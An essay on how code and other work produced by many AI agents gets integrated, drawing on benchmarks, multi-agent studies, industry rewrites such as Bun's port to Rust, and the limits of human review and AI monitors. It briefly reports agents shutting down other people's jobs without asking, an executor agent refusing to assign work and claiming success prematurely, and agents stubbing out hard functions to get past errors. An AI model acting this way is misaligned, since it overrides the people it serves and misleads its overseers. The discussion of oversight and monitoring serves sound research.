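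Brusoni and his coauthors attribute this to two features of the product. Its component technologies improved at different speeds, and engineers couldn't predict all the ways the components would affect one another. A new controller might make a different fuel pump worthwhile, and a firm that knew only the controller's specification wouldn't notice. If a product's interfaces are stable and well understood, its maker can safely know less. The shop could buy a currency converter from its description alone, but its head engineer would need to know something about banks to notice that an order for refund code leaves out the sixty-second rule.

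### Open source and published standards

Many successful programs seem to have no chief architect. The early Apache web server is an example, though a small group wrote most of its code. Its developers made important decisions by voting, and almost 400 people contributed code. Audris Mockus, Roy Fielding and James Herbsleb found that 15 of them had written 88 percent of the added lines. The small group knew most of the code, and the other contributors supplied fixes to less central parts.

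Modular design makes such projects possible. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed in 1972 that each module should hide one decision that is likely to change, so that people working on other modules don't need to know it. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) warns that AI-generated code does not automatically respect these hidden decisions. Someone also has to choose what to hide. When Netscape released the code of its browser in 1998 as Mozilla, a change to one file could directly or indirectly affect about 17 percent of the others on average. A small team then deliberately reorganized the code, and the figure fell below 3 percent.

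Published standards can even coordinate people who never meet. Under the international standard ISO 8601, 3 April 2026 is written as 2026-04-03. If the shop's three date workers had all followed it, their date formats would have matched without any of them knowing about the others. The standards committee had done that integration work decades before the shop existed, but someone at the shop would still have had to include the standard in all three orders.

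Maintainers and standards committees are integrators for part of the work. A maintainer can reject a contribution that works but doesn't belong. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a finding from OpenStack, a large open-source system for running data centers. Reviewers there point out signs of decay in the overall structure, such as two pieces of code that do the same thing, and contributors deal with most of them. A standards committee is less involved in any one product. It makes two products compatible, but it can't tell the shop whether its fraud check should get more memory than its accounts.

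These projects are evidence against the strict version of Brooks's claim, that one mind must hold the design. They are much weaker evidence that a design can be coherent without integrators. Open-source projects whose contributors failed to agree on a design also tend to disappear, so the famous ones probably make coordination look easier than it is.

### When AI agents extend a program one job at a time

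*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing a program with no integrator. It gave AI agents 36 programming problems that grow over a total of 196 stages. At each stage, an agent starts a new session with a new specification and the code so far, but without the earlier conversations or any knowledge of what later stages will require. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files and later adds JavaScript, C++ and other languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the tool makes the later stages much harder.

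The researchers measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, and erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is in overcomplicated functions. They calculated a function's complexity as its number of independent paths times the square root of its length in lines, and called it overcomplicated if it had more than ten paths. Suppose a program has six functions with 8 paths and 25 lines each, and one with 24 paths and 100 lines. The six small functions have a complexity of 8 × 5 = 40 each, or 240 together, and the large one has a complexity of 24 × 10 = 240. Only the large one is overcomplicated, so erosion is 240 / 480 = 0.5.

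They compared the agents' code with 473 Python projects from the code-sharing site GitHub:

| | Agents | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The last row exaggerates the difference, since an agent's step adds a whole feature and a step in a GitHub project may be a small correction. The experiment also had no agents that remembered the earlier stages, so it can't show how much of the decay came from starting without that memory. Nobody reviewed the design or ordered a cleanup during the experiment.

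As with the robot's choice of door, an agent in this test has little reason to reorganize the code, because the effort counts against the current stage and the benefit comes later. One program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages as agents kept adding special cases to it.

Newer models write less repetitive code. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting has a verbosity of 0.16, below the average for the GitHub projects. But its erosion is still 0.56, and it passes every test for the current and earlier stages only 16 percent of the time, which is the best result so far.

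Breaking existing features is a separate problem from writing untidy code. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents work through 98 development goals from the histories of seven open-source projects, building on their own earlier work. Models that score above 80 percent on isolated tasks scored at most 38 percent. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but they also broke working features, and their early mistakes spread into later tasks faster than they could fix them.

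Studies of real projects find less severe problems, perhaps because people still decide which changes to accept. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined about 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) written by AI tools. Of the problems they could track, most of them minor, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version of the code. People leave minor problems in place too, so this figure alone doesn't show that AI code is worse than human code.

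*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar ones that hadn't. In the six months after adoption, their code grew by 12.8 percent relative to the other projects, but the number of structural faults, such as packages that depend on each other in a circle, hardly changed. Six months may be too short for such faults to appear. Agents may also have worked mostly within a structure that people had already designed, in which case any untidiness would stay inside the individual parts.

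### What has to be unified

A document would be the easiest integrator to provide. Many teams now write a context file, a page or so of instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) includes an experiment in which agents had no architectural guidance, and it supports the idea that they do better with it. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that after projects adopted agents, code complexity rose by 53 percent in those without context files and by 27 percent in those with them. Teams that write these files may be more careful in general, so the files may account for only part of the difference.

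Written instructions also have limits. Orlanski and colleagues gave agents a list of bad habits to avoid, which cut the average erosion of GPT-5.5's code from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the GitHub average. But the share of stages it fully solved also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. In most cases the code started out cleaner but still got worse from stage to stage. An agent can't learn from a list of habits that the particular program it is working on has outgrown its design.

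A document can also be wrong from the start. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked context files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code. Only about 2 percent of the descriptions of where things were located had real errors. But the existing code already broke at least 33 of the 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others when those rules were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. An agent that reads such a rule learns one design from the file and another from the code. In the company projects that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues examined, teams never revised 74 percent of their AI configuration files after first saving them.

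*Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) compared how agents changed programs built on two architectures. For one architecture, none of the instructions tested changed the resulting structure, but an AI reviewer that considered whether the parts belonged together did change it.

The decisions that several parts depend on have to be unified, and so does the authority to change them. One person or a small group can hold that authority. Guido van Rossum had the final say over the programming language Python for more than 25 years. After he stepped down in 2018, its developers elected a council of five, and development continued. A document can preserve the decisions while the people change, as the plan of Reims did, but only people or systems that examine the whole program can detect when a decision no longer suits it.

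For the shop, this could mean a page of rules and someone in charge of it. That person would need the power to reject completed work even when it meets the instructions, and to order jobs that only reorganize the program, since no worker on refunds or accounts will volunteer for those.

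## What teams of AI agents gain and lose with a coordinator

Researchers can test the effect of a coordinator more directly in teams of AI agents than in companies. They can give the same tasks to copies of the same model and change only who talks to whom and who is in charge, whereas nobody can run the same company both with and without a chief architect.

Suppose the shop wants to know why refunds failed last week. The clues are in the bank's messages, recent code changes and the server logs. One agent can read all of these and connect what it finds, but this takes a while and may fill its context window.

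Three independent agents can read one source each at the same time, and a program can then join their reports without comparing them. One report might mention that the bank rejects refunds sent within a minute, and another that somebody removed a sixty-second wait. The combined report then contains the answer, but no agent has connected the two facts. If the agents can message one another, any of them can make the connection, as long as it receives the right message before it finishes. A coordinator that receives all three reports can also make the connection if both agents thought their facts were worth reporting.

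Messages also take time and use tokens. If 20 agents each write to all the others once, they send 20 × 19 = 380 messages. If a coordinator writes to 20 workers and each replies once, they send only 40, but the coordinator has to make sense of 20 reports.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared these arrangements on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested 260 combinations in all, with the same tools and instructions for each arrangement. These are the average success rates on five of the six sets:

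| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Agents that talk | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Crafting in a Minecraft world | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. Crafting, however, is sequential. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone in place and crafts the wall. A team with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third do the crafting. The team used much of its budget on messages about the task.

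Across all the tasks, the teams' gains and losses almost exactly canceled out. The differences in fixing software faults are too small to rank the arrangements, since the researchers tried each combination on only 20 faults. They also tested a hybrid in which agents had a coordinator and could message one another. It took six times as many turns as a single agent and did slightly worse overall than teams with only a coordinator or only messaging.

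The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how much more often the agents fail. Independent agents failed 63 percent of the tasks, compared with 53 percent for single agents and 54 percent for teams with a coordinator. But a coordinator did help agents avoid overlooking facts that somebody had already established, which matters when work is split. The rate of such errors was between 16 and 25 percent for single agents and 8 percent under a coordinator.

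Kim and colleagues say they gave every arrangement the same number of tokens. But they also report that teams with a coordinator had almost the same success rate as single agents and only about a third as many successes per token, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, the extra computing may explain part of the teams' gain in financial analysis, while their losses in crafting happened despite it.

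Teams tended to do worse than one agent when that agent could already solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This is only a tendency, as the office work shows, and the evidence for it is weaker when the analysis is adjusted for having only six kinds of task. If the tendency holds, teams will add less as models improve.

Larger teams also take more turns. A curve fitted to the results predicts about 157 turns for ten agents and about 7 for one, so on a fixed budget each turn in a large team would have to be very short. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, but the total number of tokens kept rising as the teams grew.

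### One agent for everyone or one each

The agents in those tests shared a goal, but the workers on the shop's fraud check and monthly accounts have different instructions and compete for the same memory. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied conflicts of this kind in 77 scenarios.

In one set, 4 to 16 researchers each asked for a queue of jobs to run overnight, but their shared token budget was too small for all the jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. With a separate agent for each researcher, the group achieved 30 percent if the agents could message one another and 7 percent if they couldn't.

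Many of the agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. By contrast, GPT and Qwen agents often shut down or shrank other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run.

Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size. When it was told to rank the jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent serving everyone. So the work could be split among several agents as long as something compared their jobs.

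Sometimes agents can use a rule to make the comparison. In another test, four agents each had to get a correction into a shared program before a deadline, and there wasn't time for all four. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 81 percent of the best possible value, while a single agent achieved 92 percent. When the separate agents knew the release manager's order of priority, they reached about 97 percent, with or without a lead. The shop's rule that overnight work gives up memory first would work the same way.

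In other tests, agents acting as personal assistants arranged group meals and trips in which one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order was almost always sent this request, but only 47 to 67 percent of runs had the message in that agent's context window when it ordered. Letting only a lead agent place the order barely helped. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked better. Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, 73 percent succeeded with this block, compared with 46 percent when they were simply run again.

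Opus 5 agents at a simulated clinic had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, sometimes with the facts scattered over several calls. In 57 percent of the failures where the facts were scattered, the agent dealing with the patient had every relevant fact but still didn't make the booking. Firmer instructions raised the agents' overall success rate from 71 to 95 percent. A single agent handling every caller succeeded in 84 percent of cases, but it doesn't seem to have received the firmer instructions, so it might have improved too.

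Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as lasting peers with no hierarchy. Bounded tasks resemble requests to a tool, so they should suit teams of agents as long as a person or system is making the requests.

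### A browser with hundreds of workers

Most of the evidence on projects that take days or weeks comes from developers describing their own systems. For example, Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, has described having agents build a web browser from scratch.

Lin recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the first team had no hierarchy. Agents chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file that only one agent could edit at a time, so 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Letting them read the file freely reduced the waiting, but they still made small, safe changes and avoided hard problems.

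Cursor next gave the agents separate roles, as Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases*. A planner wrote a plan, an executor assigned its tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't easily change along the way. Cursor then put the executor in charge of nearly everything: planning, assigning tasks, reviewing code, merging the results and deciding when the project was finished. The executor began to stop work at random, refuse to assign more than a few tasks and announce success too early.

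In the design that worked, a root planner owns the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Workers complete single tasks without talking to each other, and each sends its planner one handoff with the result and any concerns. The system ran for a week without human intervention and wrote more than a million lines of code. At its peak it ran about 2,000 agents at once, Lin told the programmer Simon Willison.

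Cursor had also added an agent it called an integrator, which checked every change and resolved conflicts before the change could be added to the program. Hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it, and Cursor removed it. At the system's peak of about 1,000 changes an hour, a single checker would have had 3.6 seconds for each. The root planner still divided the work and was responsible for the whole project, so the system kept an integrator in the wider sense, but not one that had to inspect every change.

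The planners couldn't make up for poor instructions. An early version of the browser had a design that couldn't be extended into a full browser, and Lin blames the original specification. Agents also neglected speed until people gave them explicit instructions and time limits.

### The same database built twice

Cursor later compared an old and a new version of its system by having each rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, using the same models for the same length of time. In the old system, two planners sometimes designed the same thing in different ways without knowing it. The new system required planners to settle shared questions before delegating and to record the answers in documents that the code referred to. When two workers edited the same lines, a neutral agent resolved the conflict.

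Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that after four hours the new system had passed between 73 and 85 percent of a hidden set of tests, depending on the models, compared with between 11 and 77 percent for the old one. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits and three separate packages for handling queries before Cursor paused it in its second hour. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

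Better coordination evidently helped a great deal, but Cursor changed too many things at once to show which of them helped most. It also didn't formally grade any agents working alone on the task, so the results can't show whether using a team was worthwhile.

The cost ranged from $1,339, with a strong model planning and a cheap one doing the work, to $10,565, with a strong model in every role. Quality was similar. In web research, by contrast, Kim and colleagues found that capable workers mattered more than a capable coordinator. This may be because someone searching the web has to judge each page as it turns up, while Cursor's planners had settled most of the hard questions before the workers started.

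### A compiler with no manager

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler without a coordinating agent. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small file named after the task, did the work and merged the result. A new session then started with no memory of the last one.

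This sounds a lot like the scheme that failed at Cursor, but here every task had its own file, so agents didn't have to queue for a shared one. Probably more important, Carlini's agents had many separate failing tests, so each could pick a different one to fix.

The agents ran out of separate tests to work on when they tried to compile the Linux operating system, which was in effect one enormous test. All 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's corrections. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handle the rest. If Linux worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had handled. This let the agents look for different faults in different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for pairs.

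Carlini did much of the integration himself, since he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He also assigned agents to remove duplicate code and criticize the overall design. Even so, new features often broke old ones toward the end, and he couldn't fully fix this.

### Proofs with thousands of parts

In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the proof, which has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told them what to work on next.

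Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed by Peng and colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia laboratory, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent can see in the tree which theorems still need a proof and what depends on them, so it can choose its next job without asking anyone.

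Anthropic later repeated the project with 1,000 agents, which used general tools and a shared database (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the time as 30 hours, nearly nine times faster than the first run. The faster run may have used more agent time in total. If the first team had 50 agents running throughout, it used 13,200 agent-hours, while 1,000 agents running for 30 hours would use 30,000.

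| Project | Agents | Time | Human direction | Cost or computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | up to about 2,000 | about a week | instructions revised between runs | trillions of tokens |
| C compiler | 16 | two weeks | one researcher, mostly on tests | just under $20,000 |
| Fermat, first proof | dozens | 11 days | occasional instructions | 6 billion output tokens |
| Fermat, second proof | 1,000 | 30 hours | not given | not given |

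Anthropic doesn't give a price for the first Fermat proof. At its Fable 5.2 rate of $40 per million output tokens, the output alone would cost $240,000.

### When a checker can replace an integrator

Lean makes it unusually safe to split a proof among agents. Suppose theorem C follows from theorems A and B. One agent can prove C while others work on A and B, because it needs only their statements. Lean checks that the proof of C uses nothing else, which rules out unwritten dependencies like the one between the shop's refunds and the sixty-second wait. Replacing one correct proof of A with another also can't make C false. Drexler's argument requires narrow connections like these, and Lean enforces them.

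Lean doesn't check whether the statements being proved are the right ones. A separate program had to confirm that the final theorem was Fermat's, and the agents took their overall plan from a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof. Mathematicians had therefore done much of the work of fitting the parts together in the 1990s. The agents' proof also didn't have to be short or elegant, and it is more than five times the size of Lean's main mathematics library.

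Tests do the same job less completely, because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. Suppose 5 percent of changes break something and the tests catch 90 percent of the breakages. Of the shop's 200 jobs, ten would break something and one breakage would go unnoticed. A team of agents making 20,000 changes would leave 100 unnoticed, so faster teams need better tests. Willison calls the existing web browser tests the "cheat code" for building a browser with AI.

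A program can also pass every test and still be badly designed. When Claude Fable 5 did the planning, both of Cursor's systems eventually produced a database that passed the full set of tests. The old system's database took 64,305 lines of code and the new system's took 9,908, a difference that anyone maintaining the programs would notice. Chris Lattner, a leading compiler designer, reached a related conclusion after reviewing Carlini's compiler. As Willison (2026) summarizes it in *The Claude C Compiler*, design and stewardship become more important as AI automates the writing of code.

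For the shop, a test that assembled a customer's statement from all three sources of dates would have exposed the clashing formats in January. A test that imitated the partner bank would have stopped the worker from removing the wait in September. Someone would have had to foresee each problem, though. A test can also enforce the server's 8-gigabyte limit, but it can't show whether the fraud check or the accounts should use less.

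Much of the work people care about has no such check, including choosing a research strategy or deciding which customers a shop should serve. Splitting this work can still help if the parts hardly affect each other, as in the financial analysis. If they do, agents can review the work instead. Cursor gave its reviewers different information and different models because no single reviewer caught everything. But reviewers can agree on a mistake, and they need some idea of what the whole is for to judge whether a part belongs in it. The shop's reviewers would still have to get that idea from its head engineer or an agent in the same position.

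## Whether human managers can hold the work together

Drexler wants people like the shop's head engineer to keep the job of integrating the work. Drexler argues that an AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, so people can benefit from its judgment without handing over the choice. For example, the head engineer might pick from a few proposals for the next quarter.

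This argument depends on the difference between tactics and strategy. A system that launches defensive missiles or trades shares has to react faster than any person could, so competition favors letting it act alone. Strategic plans cover months or years, and their quality matters more than how quickly people choose them. People can also plan fast reactions in advance. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, although it calls for a very quick response. In an emergency, a leader could still scan a list of good options and choose one by instinct.

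In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo doubts that competition would leave a human leader in charge. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, or on how another AI carries it out, he writes, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The company might then merge its AI services into one system that both decides and acts, perhaps to maximize shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and finds it more relevant than other threats.

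Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority because the higher the decisions they give up, the greater the risk and the smaller the benefit. He makes an exception for leaders who lose the trust of someone more powerful, and that exception seems to cover Ngo's example. A chief executive answers to a board, which could well lose trust in the executive if it saw their changes make the AI's plans worse year after year. The shop's owner is in a stronger position. Whether the shop should grow quickly or stay small depends partly on what the owner wants, so an AI can't easily give a better answer than the owner.

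Both arguments are about large decisions, but many of the shop's problems came from small ones, such as the choice of a date format. Small decisions are rarely urgent, so a person can usually make them fast enough, but there are a lot of them and each takes some attention.

### How many agents one person can direct

Researchers in human-robot interaction use a simple formula for the number of robots one operator can control, which they call fan-out. It works for AI agents too. Suppose an agent runs for N minutes without help and then needs A minutes of a person's attention before it can continue. Each agent then goes through a cycle of N + A minutes and uses the person for A of them. The person can fit (N + A)/A agents into one cycle, so

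agents per person = 1 + N/A.

If each agent can work unattended for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, the head engineer can manage 1 + 30/10 = 4 agents. While the engineer deals with one, the other three are working. Four is the best case, because if two agents finish at the same moment, one has to wait.

The engineer also has to remember what each agent was doing and why. If that takes 5 minutes at every switch, each agent needs 15 minutes of attention, and the answer falls to 1 + 30/15 = 3. The table shows what happens when the runs get longer or the agents get faster:

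| | Minutes unattended | Minutes of attention | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Longer runs, same review | 120 | 15 | 9 |
| Longer runs, review in proportion | 120 | 45 | 3.7 |
| Same work done ten times faster | 3 | 15 | 1.2 |

Longer runs let an engineer manage three times as many agents only if the engineer still spends 10 minutes on each review, with four times as much work to check. Reviewing everything as closely as before would take 40 minutes, and longer runs would then save only some of the time spent switching. The review may take even longer, since the agent will have built more work on top of any early mistake.

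Faster agents lower the number because they need attention again sooner. At 15 minutes each, the engineer can review four jobs an hour, however many agents are running. Reviewing the shop's 200 jobs a year takes 50 hours, which one person can easily manage. At 200 jobs an hour, the shop would need 50 people reviewing without a break and somebody to coordinate them.

The formula also treats each agent's work as separate, so a manager at full fan-out has no time left for tradeoffs between tasks. An engineer who spends 15 minutes on the fraud check and then 15 on the accounts may never compare how much memory the two use. Suppose the engineer also compares each result with every other agent's work, at one minute per comparison. With three agents, each review then takes 17 minutes, or 51 minutes for all three, but an agent's whole cycle lasts only 47. The engineer can therefore manage only two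 agents. For two-hour runs with short reviews, the same comparisons reduce the number from nine to six.

### What happened to review when output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of completed pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

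The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer's pull requests rose from 21 a month to 44, and the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. In the researchers' main estimate, AI accounted for only part of the increase, raising a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

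| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Since the total number of pull requests had tripled, roughly nine times as many went without any human review. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month both before and after, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This is consistent with people having a fixed amount of careful attention and dealing with the extra work by approving it.

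As far as He and colleagues could measure, engineers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and the need for follow-up fixes did not rise. Some of the lost human review may therefore have done little good, or the AI reviewers may have replaced it well. But engineers reverse a change when somebody notices it caused trouble, usually soon afterward. The shop's clashing date formats would not have shown up in such figures, because they caused no trouble until the end of the year. The researchers say their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain.

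Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity much more than it increased finished releases. A shortage of attention after the coding stage would produce this pattern, though so would other delays between writing code and releasing it.

People at AI companies describe losing track of their own projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who said that on some days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said he barely looks at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher said people now have to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another copy wrote. These are anecdotes from people who use AI more heavily than almost anyone else. But Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading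 open-source AI projects and found that people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew.

Less practice may also make people worse at reviewing. In randomized experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, and it didn't save much time on average. A manager who no longer reads the work may gradually lose the knowledge they need to choose among proposals.

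Ngo's chief executive may therefore keep the title and the right to refuse but still lose control, approving nearly everything because there is no time to form a different opinion.

### One engineer and a million lines

Some engineers have directed far more work than the fan-out formula seems to allow. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used about 64 copies of Claude at a time to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and it kept leaking memory and crashing. Sumner wanted it in Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these faults.

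Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says the rewrite took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing. He thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but the result is public and people have been using it. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June.

The finished change added about a million lines. Sumner would have had to read about 150 lines a minute to get through them all in eleven ten-hour days. If he had reviewed 64 agents in turn for 15 minutes each, each agent would have run alone for almost 16 hours between reviews.

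Instead, Sumner supervised the procedures the agents followed. At most four procedures ran at once, with 16 agents in each. Within a procedure, one agent wrote a change and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Another agent then applied their corrections.

When something went wrong, Sumner changed the procedure and left the agents to fix the code. For example, some agents got around errors by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He could manage the agents with little attention because a single instruction corrected all of them.

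In a similar project, GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agents from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that the rewrite took 14.5 weeks and cost about $120,000 for more than 800,000 lines. GitHub advertised it as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović calls that true only in a narrow sense, because Stephen Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. Even with their review, no human read all the new code.

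Toub's project proceeded in stages while GitHub kept releasing new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Its 128 pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Carefully reviewing 6,000 lines takes far longer than 10 minutes, so GitHub must have relied heavily on automated tests as well as reviewers.

### Why a copy is easier to manage

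Both projects started from a working program, so people had already made most of the decisions about how the parts should fit together. Sumner chose to keep the old version of Bun's architecture and asked for a file-by-file translation, so an agent could answer almost any question about what the new code should do by looking at the old code.

Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on Zig or Rust, so the same tests could be run on both versions. Before the agents started, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, which Claude recorded in a guide. He tried the procedure on three files before extending it to all 1,448.

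Copying can even preserve context that nobody understands. An agent translating the shop's refund code line by line would have kept the sixty-second wait without knowing about the bank.

The port still introduced 19 known faults, which Bun's developers have since fixed. One came from a failed handoff. An agent gave a storage area a small temporary size and left a comment that a later phase would set the right one, but the later phase never did. Bun could then keep track of only about 270,000 file names, down from 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The comment was clear and in the right place, but no job included acting on it, and neither the reviewers nor the tests caught the omission.

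Speed also made the work easier to integrate. People normally keep changing the old program during a rewrite, and the new one has to include those changes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how this can turn a nine-month estimate into two years. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, so the old program had little time to change.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) also lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, so Bun is not an isolated case. Results on other kinds of work are more mixed. Microsoft used a coding agent on the core code of .NET for ten months, and daily.dev summarizes the results from 878 pull requests. The agent succeeded on 84.7 percent of cleanup and removal tasks but only 54.5 percent of tasks meant to improve performance. It did well on mechanical jobs with a clear scope and struggled with architectural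 judgment. Reviewing code replaced writing it as the slowest step.

Old programs can be hard to change even when they work, because many of their constraints exist only in people's memories or in other teams' expectations (Osmani, 2026, *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*). Unsupervised agents may then produce something that works but has the wrong design. Microsoft advertised for engineers to help it reach a goal of one engineer, one month and a million lines of code. In response, van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, called it dangerously naive to think a few engineers could modernize a multi-million-line program in months. Sumner's port produced a million lines in less than half a month, but the warning remains reasonable for an old banking system that has no comparable tests and whose designers retired years ago.

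The shop could therefore let one engineer direct the translation of its whole program into another programming language, if it had good tests. Deciding how the program should change to handle sales in euros would take much more of the engineer's attention, because there would be no earlier version to compare the result with.

### When help with managing becomes managing

AI can also help managers use their limited attention better. Drexler suggests systems that describe a complex proposal by its likely effects on people, and models that predict people's concerns and direct their attention to the parts that matter. He thinks consulting them could make human judgments extraordinarily well informed. Whether the manager still integrates the work depends on how much the AI decides before the manager sees anything.

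The writer of a summary saves the reader time by choosing what to leave out. Suppose an AI summarizes job 140 as "removes an unnecessary delay and makes refunds faster". The head engineer would approve this at once. The summary follows from the code and the tests, but the engineer needed to judge whether the delay was unnecessary. It would be better to write that the worker could find no reason for the delay, so the engineer would know to ask about it.

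Another approach is to have AI flag unusual cases and let the rest through. Suppose 100 of the shop's 10,000 changes need a person's judgment. A monitor flags 90 of those, along with 5 percent of the ordinary changes, for a total of 585. At 15 minutes each, the engineer needs about 146 hours to review them, compared with 2,500 hours to review every change. The ten changes the monitor missed go through without review. If the engineer also spends 50 hours checking 200 unflagged changes at random, the chance of finding any of the ten is only about 19 percent.

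These figures assume that the monitor can recognize a problem in a single change. In an integration failure, each change often looks normal on its own. A monitor examining each of the three date jobs separately would have had no reason to flag any of them. To find the clash, it would have had to compare the jobs and decide which differences matter, which is part of the integrator's work.

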